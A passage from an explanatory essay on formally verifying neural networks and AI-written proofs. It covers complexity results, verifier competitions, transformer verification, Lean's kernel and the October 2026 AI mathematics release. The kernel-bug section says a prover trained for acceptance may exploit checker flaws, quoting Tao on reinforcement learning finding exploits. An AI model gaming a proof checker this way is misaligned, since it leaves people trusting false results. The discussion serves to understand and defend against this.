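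This can happen with as few as two hidden units. Let $s$ be the entry for sex, coded as 0 or 1, and let $m$ be a customer's income, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. For the function $g$, take ReLU, a very common choice, which keeps positive numbers as they are and turns negative numbers into 0. The network computes a score

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(m + s) + \mathrm{ReLU}(m + 1 - s).$$

Changing $s$ from 0 to 1 swaps the two terms, so the score stays the same at every income. Someone tracing paths would find two from sex to the score, and could conclude only that an influence is possible. Proving that there is none requires studying the function the network learned as well as its wiring. The specification would be false if it also allowed $s = 0.5$, because with that value the score at $m = -0.5$ would be 0 instead of 0.5.

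### Three properties that are hard to check

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) examines how hard such proofs are in general. Three of the properties it covers are close to ones already discussed here.

Non-interference comes from computer security. Each input has secret and public entries, and any two inputs with the same public entries must give the same output. The bank's missing arrow is an example, with sex as the secret entry. Monotonicity means that raising a chosen entry never lowers the output. The rule that adding asthma to a record must never lower the predicted risk is an example, and Wurm notes that regulators impose similar rules in credit scoring and insurance pricing. Counterfactual fairness, in Wurm's version, means that switching a protected entry such as sex never changes the decision, though the underlying scores may change. This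 version ignores effects that reach the decision through other variables, whereas the credit test by Javaloy and colleagues included them.

Checking any of the three properties in a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. A problem is in the class co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the proof is a counterexample, such as two forms that differ only in sex but receive different scores. Nobody knows of a similarly short proof for every "yes" answer. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in co-NP, so a method that was fast on all ReLU networks could be used to solve all of those problems quickly.

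Checking non-interference amounts to comparing two copies of the network that receive the same income but have separate entries for sex. The network satisfies non-interference exactly when the copies always give the same output. Any program that can decide whether two networks compute the same function can therefore decide non-interference, once someone has written code to make the copies and give them the same public inputs.

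To show that the problem is hard, Wurm turns logic puzzles into networks. Take the formula "(a or b) and (not a or not b)", which is true when exactly one of a and b is true. (Wurm's clauses have three terms each, but two are enough here.) The network has one input for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and works as follows:

1. For each variable, it computes one number for "a is true", which is $2a - 1$ cut off below 0 and above 1, and one for "a is false", which is $1 - 2a$ cut off in the same way.
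2. For each clause, it adds up the numbers for the clause's terms and caps the sum at 1. The result is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't.
3. It adds up the clauses, subtracts one less than the number of clauses, and applies ReLU.

If a is true and b is false, both clauses hold and the output is $2 - 1 = 1$. If both variables are true, only one clause holds and the output is 0. If we add the clauses "(a or not b)" and "(not a or b)", no choice of a and b satisfies all four, so the output is always 0. This also holds for inputs between 0 and 1, because Wurm proves that they never satisfy more clauses than the true-or-false values they round to.

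The final step is to declare every input secret. Non-interference then means that the output never changes, which is true exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. A fast test for non-interference would therefore also be a fast way to decide whether a formula can be satisfied, a famously hard problem known as 3-SAT. The networks needn't be large, since a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses takes about 1,200 units.

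### What the hardness result implies

The result is about the worst case. No method can be fast on every network if P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have answers that are quick to check but slow to find. Most computer scientists believe the conjecture, but nobody has proved it. Even if it is true, a particular network may be easy to verify, and so may most of the networks that people train. But the hard cases extend beyond a few unusual settings of the weights. Wurm cites a 2026 result by Mojtaba Soltanalian that, under an assumption similar to P ≠ NP, adding random noise to every weight doesn't make exact verification fast on average.

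Researchers could once make the stronger claim that the time needed must grow exponentially with the size of the problem. They relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that every method for 3-SAT takes exponential time. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis by finding an algorithm whose running time, as Aaronson (2026) reported on a complexity theory blog, grows roughly like $\exp(n/\sqrt{\log n})$ for $n$ variables. Wurm's results stand because co-NP-completeness never depended on the hypothesis. The new algorithm doesn't make verification practical either, since $\sqrt{\log n}$ is only about 2 for a hundred variables and less than 4 for a million. But the hypothesis is no longer a reason to think that all future verifiers must take exponential time.

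Designers can avoid the check by building networks that are monotone by construction. Wurm considers this reasonable, since it replaces a co-NP-complete problem with a rule that anyone can confirm by looking at the design.

### Exact independence is usually the wrong demand

The exact question may well be easy to answer for an ordinary trained network, and the answer is almost always no. If the secret input is correlated with anything in the training data, the network will normally learn to depend on it, though often far too little to matter. Two forms with scores of 0.4130 and 0.4131 are enough to refute non-interference. Wurm concludes that exact non-interference is the wrong specification for a trained model, and that people really want the output not to depend appreciably on the secret.

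Wurm proposes a replacement called output indistinguishability. For a chosen tolerance $\delta$, every man's form must have some woman's form whose output is within $\delta$ of his, and vice versa. This is harder to check because confirming a counterexample, such as a man's form that has no such match, means searching through all the women's forms. Wurm proves that the problem is at most one level above co-NP in the standard ranking of difficulty, and conjectures that it is as hard as any problem at that level. Deciding whether someone has planted a trigger in a network, such as a small patch that forces one label on every image, is also one level above co-NP. Wurm proves that no reasonable number of calls to an ordinary verifier can always decide whether a trigger exists, unless the ranking collapses, which few experts expect.

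Output indistinguishability limits what an outsider could infer from an output, but it is a poor test of fairness. Suppose a network gives each man the score $m$ and each woman the score $-m$. Both groups then produce every score from −1 to 1, so the property holds perfectly, yet a man and a woman with the same high income receive opposite scores. The bank would do better to require that two forms that differ only in sex never receive scores more than $\delta$ apart. This also allows for negligible effects, and by Wurm's general argument it stays in co-NP, because it is a condition on every pair of forms and does not require a matching form to exist.

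### Why sampling can refute but not prove

A single failure refutes a claim about every input, but a sample with no failures supports only a statistical claim. If the bank runs its test on ten thousand randomly chosen forms and finds no change, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of such forms would show one, which is still up to about 300 in a million. This estimate applies to future forms only if they come from the same population. Testing proves the claim only when it covers every possible input, which is feasible for a form with ten yes-or-no boxes but not for one that also asks for income.

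Wurm's logic puzzles show how hard it can be to find a violation by testing random inputs. If only one choice of values satisfies a formula with 100 variables, the corresponding network outputs 0 everywhere except in a region that fills less than one part in $10^{30}$ of the space of inputs between 0 and 1. Someone who had tested a billion random inputs every second since the Big Bang would almost certainly have seen only zeros.

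A search that follows the slope of the function towards a violation does much better than random sampling, but it can also fail. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results of an annual competition for programs that verify neural networks. One set of 60 questions contained counterexamples designed to be hard to find. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that searches by following slopes, found none of them, while the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, found 45.

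Another entrant, SobolBox, samples inputs, looks for the extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if no output between those extremes would violate it. Its developer describes these reports as high-confidence but unsound. On 21 questions about image generators, SobolBox found 10 violations while the two best programs found 12, and the organisers penalized two of its answers.

### How a verifier covers every input

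Verifiers handle infinitely many inputs at once by calculating with ranges instead of single values. The bank's two-unit network is small enough to do this by hand. The verifier must bound the difference between the two copies, one with $s = 0$ and one with $s = 1$:

$$D = \big[\mathrm{ReLU}(m) + \mathrm{ReLU}(m+1)\big] - \big[\mathrm{ReLU}(m+1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(m)\big].$$

The simplest method passes intervals through the network. Since $m$ lies between −1 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(m)$ lies between 0 and 1, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(m+1)$ between 0 and 2. Each copy's score is therefore between 0 and 3, and $D$ is between −3 and 3. This bound is correct but useless, because the intervals don't record that both copies share the same income, so the calculation allows one copy to have its highest score while the other has its lowest.

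Better methods pass straight-line bounds through the network, which keep track of $m$. The quantity $m + 1$ is never negative here, so ReLU doesn't change it and these terms cancel. $\mathrm{ReLU}(m)$ has a bend at 0, and the verifier encloses it between two lines:

$$\frac{m}{2} \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(m) \;\le\; \frac{m+1}{2}.$$

The largest possible difference is now the upper line for one copy minus the lower line for the other, which is $1/2$ at every income, so sex changes the score by at most 0.5. If the bank's tolerance is 0.5 or more, the verifier can stop. If the tolerance is smaller, the verifier returns "unknown", because the network may satisfy the requirement even though these bounds are too loose to prove it. A verifier that can return "unknown" is called incomplete.

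To do better, the verifier splits the problem into cases at the bend. If $m \ge 0$, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(m) = m$, both copies give $2m + 1$, and $D = 0$. If $m < 0$, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(m) = 0$, both copies give $m + 1$, and again $D = 0$. The two cases cover every income, so the score is exactly independent of sex. A verifier that keeps splitting until it has either a proof or a counterexample is complete, which means that it always reaches an answer if it has enough time. (A person who noticed that the two units swap roles could skip the cases, which is how understanding a network can shorten a proof about it.)

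But the number of cases can double with every unit that might be on either side of its bend, so 300 such units could produce $2^{300}$ cases. The leading verifiers therefore combine the two ideas by computing straight-line bounds first, splitting only where the bounds are too loose, and computing new bounds in each part.

SuperSimple computes bounds but never splits a problem into subproblems. On the competition's main track of 3,373 questions, it refuted 1,007 properties and proved 544. α,β-CROWN, which does split, refuted 1,182 and proved 1,982. SuperSimple therefore refuted about 85% as many properties as α,β-CROWN but proved only about a quarter as many. Hardware accounts for some of the gap, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

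### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Here is how α,β-CROWN did on some of the competition's sets of questions. Parameters are a network's weights together with the constants it adds.

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers with safety certificates | 1,000 to 4,000 | Safety conditions over the whole space of 2 to 6 inputs | 6 | 6 | 0 |
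| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same label throughout a region containing a sentence's paraphrases | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Rules about turn advice over ranges of 5 inputs | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Encoded logic formulas | 100 to 35,000 | No input satisfies the formula | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Database and video streaming | 33,000 to 37 million | Limited error; monotonicity | 194 | 0 | 0 |
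| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to between 1 and 150,528 pixel values | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label after tiny changes to every pixel value | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Four programs solved all the logic formulas, which have up to 100 variables each and are the same kind of puzzle that makes verification hard in theory. When researchers first verified the collision-avoidance networks, some properties took days to check and some runs never finished. In 2026, three programs settled all 186 questions about these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds for each.

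A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but each of its 18 proofs covers only small changes to one image. The proofs that cover a controller's whole input space are for networks with a few thousand parameters. The way a network computes its function also matters. The program Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify.

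Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, though this tends to reduce accuracy. The competition report gives results for one set of image classifiers trained this way, each tested on 10,000 images. The smaller network classified 83.5% of the images correctly. For 66.0%, the verifier could prove that the network would still give the correct label after small changes to the image, and it ran out of time on 6.6%. A wider network was more accurate, at 85.4%, but the verifier found proofs for only 60.3% of the images and ran out of time on 14.3%.

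The sentence classifiers are the closest example in the table to checking a language model, but the comparison is limited. One of them is meant to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. A large language model first turns the sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier examines only the small classifier that takes this list as input. A counterexample is also a list of numbers, and it may not correspond to any sentence.

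None of these sets tests non-interference, which compares two runs of the same network. Until 2026 the competition's standard specification format had no direct way to state such a property. The new version does, and two sets based on the collision-avoidance networks use it. α,β-CROWN proved 46 properties and refuted 4 in the set named "isomorphic", and refuted all 50 in the set named "monotonic". Ladner and colleagues had not yet received descriptions of these sets, but if the name "monotonic" is accurate, the result suggests that training alone rarely produces exact monotonicity.

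Verifiers can be wrong. The organisers penalized 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth on the main track, and one from the winner. A claimed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but there is no such quick check for a claim that a property holds. The organisers therefore hope eventually to require verifiers to supply a proof that another program can check.

### Transformers

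The winner had more trouble with the vision transformers than with a network about 2,000 times their size. Transformers are the type of network behind modern language models, but the ones in the competition had only two or three layers and classified about 60% of images correctly. The winner found proofs for 123 of the 200 questions in the set, which somewhat understates what it can do, because the designers had removed the easiest questions. A program called ACT reported proofs for all 200. However, the designers had also removed the questions with known counterexamples, so the set can hardly show whether a program reports false proofs, and the organisers penalized ten of ACT's answers elsewhere.

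Attention is a large part of the difficulty. In an ordinary layer, the network multiplies numbers that depend on the input by fixed weights. In attention it multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input, so straight-line bounds fit less well. If $q$ and $k$ each lie between −1 and 1, their product satisfies both

$$qk \le q - k + 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad qk \le k - q + 1.$$

At $q = 1$ and $k = -1$ the product is −1. The bound on the right gives exactly −1, but the one on the left gives 3. At the opposite corner the two are reversed. An earlier method used the same bound everywhere. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) instead choose whichever bound fits better in each place, or search for the best combination. They tested this on 1,400 tasks with ten models that classify text as positive or negative. On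 most of the tasks, their bounds were more precise than the earlier method's but took longer to compute. Their method is incomplete and can raise false alarms.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests models as large as GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. It checks whether GPT-2's choice of next token stays the same under tiny changes to the numbers that represent the text, which is a much weaker property than staying the same when someone rewords the text. The calculation widens its estimated bounds by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of cases for changes of up to 0.002, but some certificates in the experiments turned out to be wrong. With a factor of 2, the share fell to 40%, and random tests and deliberate attacks found no more errors. The results are still not strict proofs, because this choice of factor relies on those tests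 not having missed any errors.

No algorithm can verify every transformer, as Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) point out in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*. They work instead with short programs in C-RASP, a simple language designed to capture what transformers can compute. One such program counts opening and closing brackets to check that they match. A conventional verifier can often prove that a program like this has a property for texts of every length, and learning and verifying a program took at most 300 seconds in total on each of their test problems. But they learn the programs from examples, because there is no practical way to translate a trained transformer into C-RASP. A proof about one of these programs therefore doesn't carry over to a transformer trained on the same task.

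## Can an opaque system's answers carry their own proof?

Nobody can yet verify everything a large transformer might do, but its users often need to know only that a particular answer is correct. Suppose the system supplies a certificate with each answer, meaning evidence that lets a simple program, the checker, confirm that the answer is correct. Then the system doesn't need to be explained, or even reliable, because the checker rejects its mistakes.

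### An answer and its evidence

Say the bank wants to split its auditors into two teams, but some pairs can't be on the same team because of a conflict of interest. We can draw this as a graph, with a dot for each auditor and a line joining each conflicting pair. The split is possible if we can colour the dots with two colours, one for each team, so that no line joins two dots of the same colour.

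Ann conflicts with Ben, Ben with Cal, Cal with Dee, and Dee with Eve. A program answers that they can be split into two teams with no conflicts inside either, and puts Ann, Cal and Eve in one team and Ben and Dee in the other. The checker goes through the four conflicts and confirms that each is between people on different teams.

If Eve and Ann also conflict, the program answers that no split is possible. This answer is harder to trust because it covers every possible split, and 1,000 auditors can be split in $2^{999}$ ways. But the program can prove it by supplying an odd cycle, which here is Ann, Ben, Cal, Dee, Eve and back to Ann. Teams must alternate along the cycle. If Ann is in team 1, then Ben is in team 2, Cal in 1, Dee in 2 and Eve in 1, which puts Eve in the same team as Ann. The checker only has to confirm that each neighbouring pair in the cycle conflicts and that the cycle has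 an odd number of people.

In *Certifying algorithms* (2011), McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues argued that programmers should design software this way in general. Mehlhorn had seen the need first-hand when an early program in the LEDA software library wrongly reported that a certain graph could not be drawn without crossing lines. With a certifying algorithm, the user has to trust only the checker (perhaps a dozen lines of code for two teams) and the short argument about alternating teams, so the program that found the answer could be a neural network making guesses.

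A certificate covers only one answer, unlike the bank's missing arrow, which covers every form. The program's next answer may come with an invalid certificate or none, and the user then knows they have no answer they can rely on. That is tolerable when planning teams, but not in a collision-avoidance system that has to act within seconds.

Some true answers may also have no short certificate. For example, most experts doubt that every network with the non-interference property has a short certificate proving it, because checking for that property is co-NP-complete. And nobody can certify that an applicant deserves a loan until someone defines exactly what "deserves" means.

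### Programs that carry proofs

In the 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee applied the same idea to whole programs and called it proof-carrying code. Suppose a computer receives a program from a stranger, and its owner wants to be sure that the program never touches memory outside its own area. The exchange works like this:

1. The owner publishes the safety rules.
2. The stranger sends the program together with a formal proof that it obeys them.
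3. The owner's computer works out from the program what has to be true for it to be safe. If the program reads item $i$ from a list of $n$ items, numbered from 0, then $0 \le i < n$ must hold at that point.
4. The computer checks that the proof establishes exactly this, and then runs the program.

A computer can check the proof mechanically, even if finding it may be hard. If someone alters the program in transit, the computer rejects it unless the proof is still valid for the altered version, in which case that version is safe too. Tegmark and Omohundro propose much the same arrangement for AI, in which the AI takes the place of the stranger supplying the program and provides a safety proof for each action it recommends.

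The owner's side has to do step 3. A stranger who could choose what to prove might send a flawless proof of something irrelevant.

### Lean and its kernel

A proof assistant is a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a language precise enough for a computer to check. Lean, the one most AI developers use, has many tools for editing, searching and filling in steps. Its creator, Leonardo de Moura, explained in an interview for Lorica (2026), *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that users need to trust only the kernel, the part that checks the finished proof. They can also export a proof and check it with a different kernel. The kernel checks a proof the same way whether it came from a mathematician, a search program or a language model.

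Mathematicians were relying on Lean in this way before AI systems wrote most of the proofs. Fields Medalist Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about one of his own theorems. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), Johan Commelin's team verified the proof with only minor corrections, and even simplified it, without fully understanding it. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) explain that once a theorem is in Lean's main library, Mathlib, other people can build on it with confidence even if they don't fully understand its proof.

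### The October 2026 release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers of new mathematics by an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, each result took, on average, roughly as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, so the model seems to have failed on most of what it tried. That would be a poor record if people had to take the model's answers on trust, but it matters much less if every success comes with a proof that a machine can check.

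Only about 45% of OpenAI's papers came with Lean code, according to a count by Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has spent years promoting Lean, in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three of the papers for errors less than 24 hours after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Buzzard notes that none of the three had Lean code.

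This is encouraging but weak evidence. If errors were equally common in both groups, all three retracted papers would still be among those without Lean code about one time in six ($0.55^3 \approx 0.17$). Buzzard also attributes the retractions to "a sign error", and if the three papers shared one mistake, the comparison provides almost no evidence. The way the kernel works is a better reason to trust the papers with Lean code, but it holds only under certain conditions.

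### What has to hold

For a certificate from Lean to replace any understanding of how the model found its proof, four things must be true:

1. The formal statement matches what people meant.
2. The definitions it relies on are right.
3. The proof uses no axioms beyond the accepted ones.
4. The checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts a proof of something false.

Buzzard turned roughly these conditions into tests for AI-written code and added a practical test, that the code must compile. This can be an obstacle. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's computer ran out of memory. The code compiled on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory that Anthropic let Buzzard use temporarily. Most people can't repeat a check like that, so they have to trust someone who has done it.

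The condition on axioms is the easiest to test. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and anyone can add one, including the theorem they were supposed to prove. Lean also has a keyword, "sorry", that fills a gap in an unfinished proof. Lean's official tool Comparator guards against both. Someone other than the prover supplies the statement and a list of permitted axioms (three in the standard example), and the tool checks the submitted proof against them. As in proof-carrying code, the side that receives the proof then decides what it has to establish.

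Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* tested the site's own pages by applying Buzzard's questions to 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all 26. Two files no longer compiled under the newest release of Lean, and eight theorems used an axiom that the pages had not listed. Thirteen statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved. One website is not a representative sample, but all its errors were outside the proofs, mostly in what people had written about them.

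### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Buzzard gives an example of how easily a formal statement goes wrong. Someone might state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as $a^n + b^n \ne c^n$ for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \ge 3$. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false, though Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the theorem, but other mistakes make a proof easier. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which researchers gave a language model the false step "$3^x = 5$, so $3^{x+2} = 51$". (The right answer is 45, since $3^{x+2} = 9 \times 3^x$.) The model's formal version declared $x$ to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean would accept a proof that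 the answer is 51. A failed proof can therefore reveal that a statement is too strong, but nothing in the proof process reveals that a statement is too weak or assumes something impossible.

AI systems often make this kind of mistake when they write the statements. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which an agent got 89.5% of graduate-level statements to compile, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. They work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in making this point, but the figures come from other researchers. Having a second model review the statements catches only some of the mistakes. In another study they cite, on software specifications, models acting as judges missed a quarter of the failures.

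In the October release, the mismatch was sometimes obvious. Buzzard estimates that of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem of its Lean code is Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily be misled.

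### When the checker is wrong

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. The conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise triple it and add 1. The disproof was worthless, even though it contained no gaps and passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda, a separate kernel written by someone else in another programming language.

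De Moura (2026) explains the bug in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Lean users can define new types of object, and the kernel has to check each definition. In some definitions nested inside others, the kernel dropped any parameter that the definition never used, without checking it first. An ill-formed parameter could therefore go undetected and lead to a proof of "False", from which every statement follows. Three days after Kumar's post, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short demonstration of the bug, and the developers had a fix an hour later.

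Nanoda did check that parameter, but an unrelated bug made it accept the ill-formed expression that Lean's kernel never checked. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's bug, and the current version no longer had it, but the disproof had passed a week-old version. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report.

Reflecting on the episode in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), who has worked on proof assistants for decades, could not think of one case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main kernel missed. De Moura's post-mortem, published two days later, gives a partial answer. By then, a security-focused AI from OpenAI had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. However, these mistakes were found through a deliberate search, not in anyone's published proof.

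The usual argument for a second checker is that two programs rarely fail in the same place. This holds for honest mistakes, because a mathematician's error would hit a bug only by chance. It is less reassuring when the prover is a model trained with rewards for getting proofs accepted. In a talk, de Moura quotes Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, warning that proof assistants must have no exploits because reinforcement learning is so good at finding them. The checker therefore needs to be better when the prover is an opaque model than when it is a human.

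Users can also be fooled without any fault in the kernel. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, Ilunga (2026) used a bug in the function that extracts parts of a text to make Lean show checkmarks beside a nonsensical proof. Someone who relies on the screen instead of rerunning the kernel separately is trusting much more than the kernel.

### Proofs about software

Lean's developers responded to the bugs with AI-written proofs about the checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) introduces con-leche, a new kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under close supervision by Joachim Breitner. "Consistent" means that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it can never accept a proof of "False" unless set theory is contradictory. The proof rules out every programming mistake in con-leche's source code that could let a contradiction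 through. When checking all of Mathlib, con-leche executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

This is somewhat circular, because the official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. A hidden bug in that kernel could in principle have made it accept a false proof, but only if the proof triggered the bug, and other kernels can recheck the proof. The compiler that turns con-leche into machine code might also introduce errors, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a second programming language, Rust, and to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would now have to affect both versions to go unnoticed. Size is a harder problem for now, because Lean's method of exporting proofs to other kernels can't yet handle developments of tens of millions of lines.

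Few cases support the argument that users needn't understand the model as well as con-leche does. Nobody has to know how Claude found the proof. The property is short to state, and logicians have studied consistency for a century, so there is little doubt about what the proof should establish.

Most software isn't like this, but AI systems now write proofs about a good deal of it. The British research agency ARIA has turned its programme on guaranteed AI towards verified software. De Moura reports that ten AI agents built a small programming language in one weekend and proved 52 theorems about it, with no gaps. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) mentions a larger project by Anthropic and the startup Theorem, in which Claude wrote a billion lines in Rocq, another proof assistant, to prove that software doesn't crash. Such a proof is worth having, but a program that never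 crashes may still do nothing useful. Keles wants people to name the properties that have been proved instead of calling software "formally verified".

Proofs about software also depend on a formal model of the program. If a language model writes that formal model from the code, it may leave out an error path, and every proof about the formal model will still be valid. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which Claude had to write a formal model of Etcd, a widely used database, and produced something close to the textbook description of the method Etcd is based on. The result passed every formal check but had little in common with Etcd's code. Across leading language models, such formal models scored close to 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the real program.

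One remedy is to prove properties of the compiled program that the machine runs. People then no longer have to trust the compiler or the programming language, but they still have to trust a formal description of the processor and of the operating system's behaviour. Keles considers this a real but modest gain. Properties also become harder to state the closer software gets to its users, since nobody has a formula for a good user interface.

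Unlike a proof, a bug found while formalising a program can be confirmed even if the formal model is unfaithful, because anyone can reproduce the bug by running the program. Tolmach and Klaus cite an Anthropic developer who had Claude formalise one of the company's own software packages, which led to 16 sets of fixes.

### The formal proof and the prose proof

Each paper in the October release contains a proof in ordinary mathematical English, and readers may assume that the Lean code confirms it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show why it may not. They gave ChatGPT a true theorem, that

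$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0 \quad \text{for } x \ge -1,$$

along with a wrong proof, which factors $p(x)$ as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and asserts that neither factor is negative. At $x = 0$ this product is −1, while $p(0) = 1$. They asked for the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. The theorem is true and the certificate is good, but the written proof is as wrong as before.

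They found milder mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds the first $m$ derivatives of a solution using $m+4$ derivatives of the function it is computed from, but the Lean version needs $m+5$. Both arguments split the function into waves with two-dimensional frequencies $k$. Each extra derivative shrinks the high-frequency terms by one power of $|k|$, and solving the equation enlarges them by one power. Four extra derivatives therefore leave terms of about $1/|k|^3$, and five leave $1/|k|^4$. In two dimensions, such terms have a finite sum whenever the power is above 2, so either argument can work. But Lean has checked only the weaker lemma, which was evidently enough for the final theorem.

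The other mismatch is in an estimate of how much the pressure contributes. The Lean code proves a different bound by a different route, and its bound contains a quantity that the paper's does not. Bastounis and colleagues show only that the Lean code can't establish whether the paper's own proof is right, and they take no position on whether it is.

Such mismatches are to be expected, given how the AI writes the Lean code. It drafts a formal proof using the written one as a guide, runs Lean, and revises until Lean accepts the result. No step compares the reasoning in the two proofs. If the written proof has an error, the AI can succeed only by departing from that proof. Translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't help, because someone would then have to check that this translation is faithful too.

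Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is deciding whether a given program will ever stop. No algorithm can do that for every program. Their claim, like Wurm's results on networks, concerns the worst case, and a mathematician may have no trouble with a particular paper.

### What is left for people to read

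But someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore the prose. Once the kernel has accepted the proof, they need to read only the formal statement and its definitions. For example, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes an earlier OpenAI release that listed its main formal results, so a reader checking the translation had twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages.

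The reply works best when the definitions come from Mathlib, which human experts have checked. Newer mathematics often needs definitions that Mathlib lacks. Buzzard reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, without a proof, depends on more than 10,000 lines of additional code. The company Axiom used its AI to prove the classification of the finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof took thousands of pages. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and as of November Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most complicated ones.

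Buzzard thinks the best evidence that those definitions are correct is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. This is reasonable for a classification, which claims that a list is complete. If someone had defined one of the groups wrongly, the correct group would probably be missing from the list, the statement would be false, and no proof would exist. A successful proof would be poor evidence that a theorem like the one about $3^x = 5$ is stated correctly, because there the mistake makes the proof possible. So even a user who never looks at a proof has to understand the statement well enough to know which kind of mistake to worry about.

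The reply doesn't cover any use of the prose beyond the theorem. For example, a mathematician who wants to apply the Navier–Stokes lemma with four extra derivatives has no certificate for that version, and must either read the proof or settle for the version with five.

The mathematician Benjamin Friedman objects to leaving any proof unread. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he accepts that results checked in Lean are true but calls this belief an appeal to authority. Mathematicians learn by looking for counterexamples to a claim and finding out why there are none. Someone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle three times, for example, soon sees why it can't. A certificate establishes that a claim is true without anyone having looked for a counterexample.

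Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal expressed the same concern in a declaration issued on 11 September 2026, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding. For generations the proxy was a good one, because nobody could solve a famous problem without new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching. The medallists fear that a fast supply of "true/false" answers will damage this process. In terms of the argument, they deny premise 4, because they think an explanation would give them something they need that no proof of correctness provides.

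Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicts that these objections will hold up poorly over time. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Nguyen points out that the classification of the finite simple groups was already more than any one person could fully absorb, and expects that interpreting what AI systems produce may take a whole community of mathematicians. But Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, and those mathematicians would have to gain that understanding by reading the proofs.

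## What can still go wrong while the guarantee holds?

A network may keep to its guaranteed structure on every input and still mislead the people who use it. The bank's graph may be false, or income may carry the information about sex that the bank wanted to keep out. The terms of a rule may mean something different inside the network from what they mean to its users. A proof also stops applying once somebody changes what it assumed. Another guarantee would solve some of these problems, but others require somebody to look inside the network or check facts about the world.

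### A false graph

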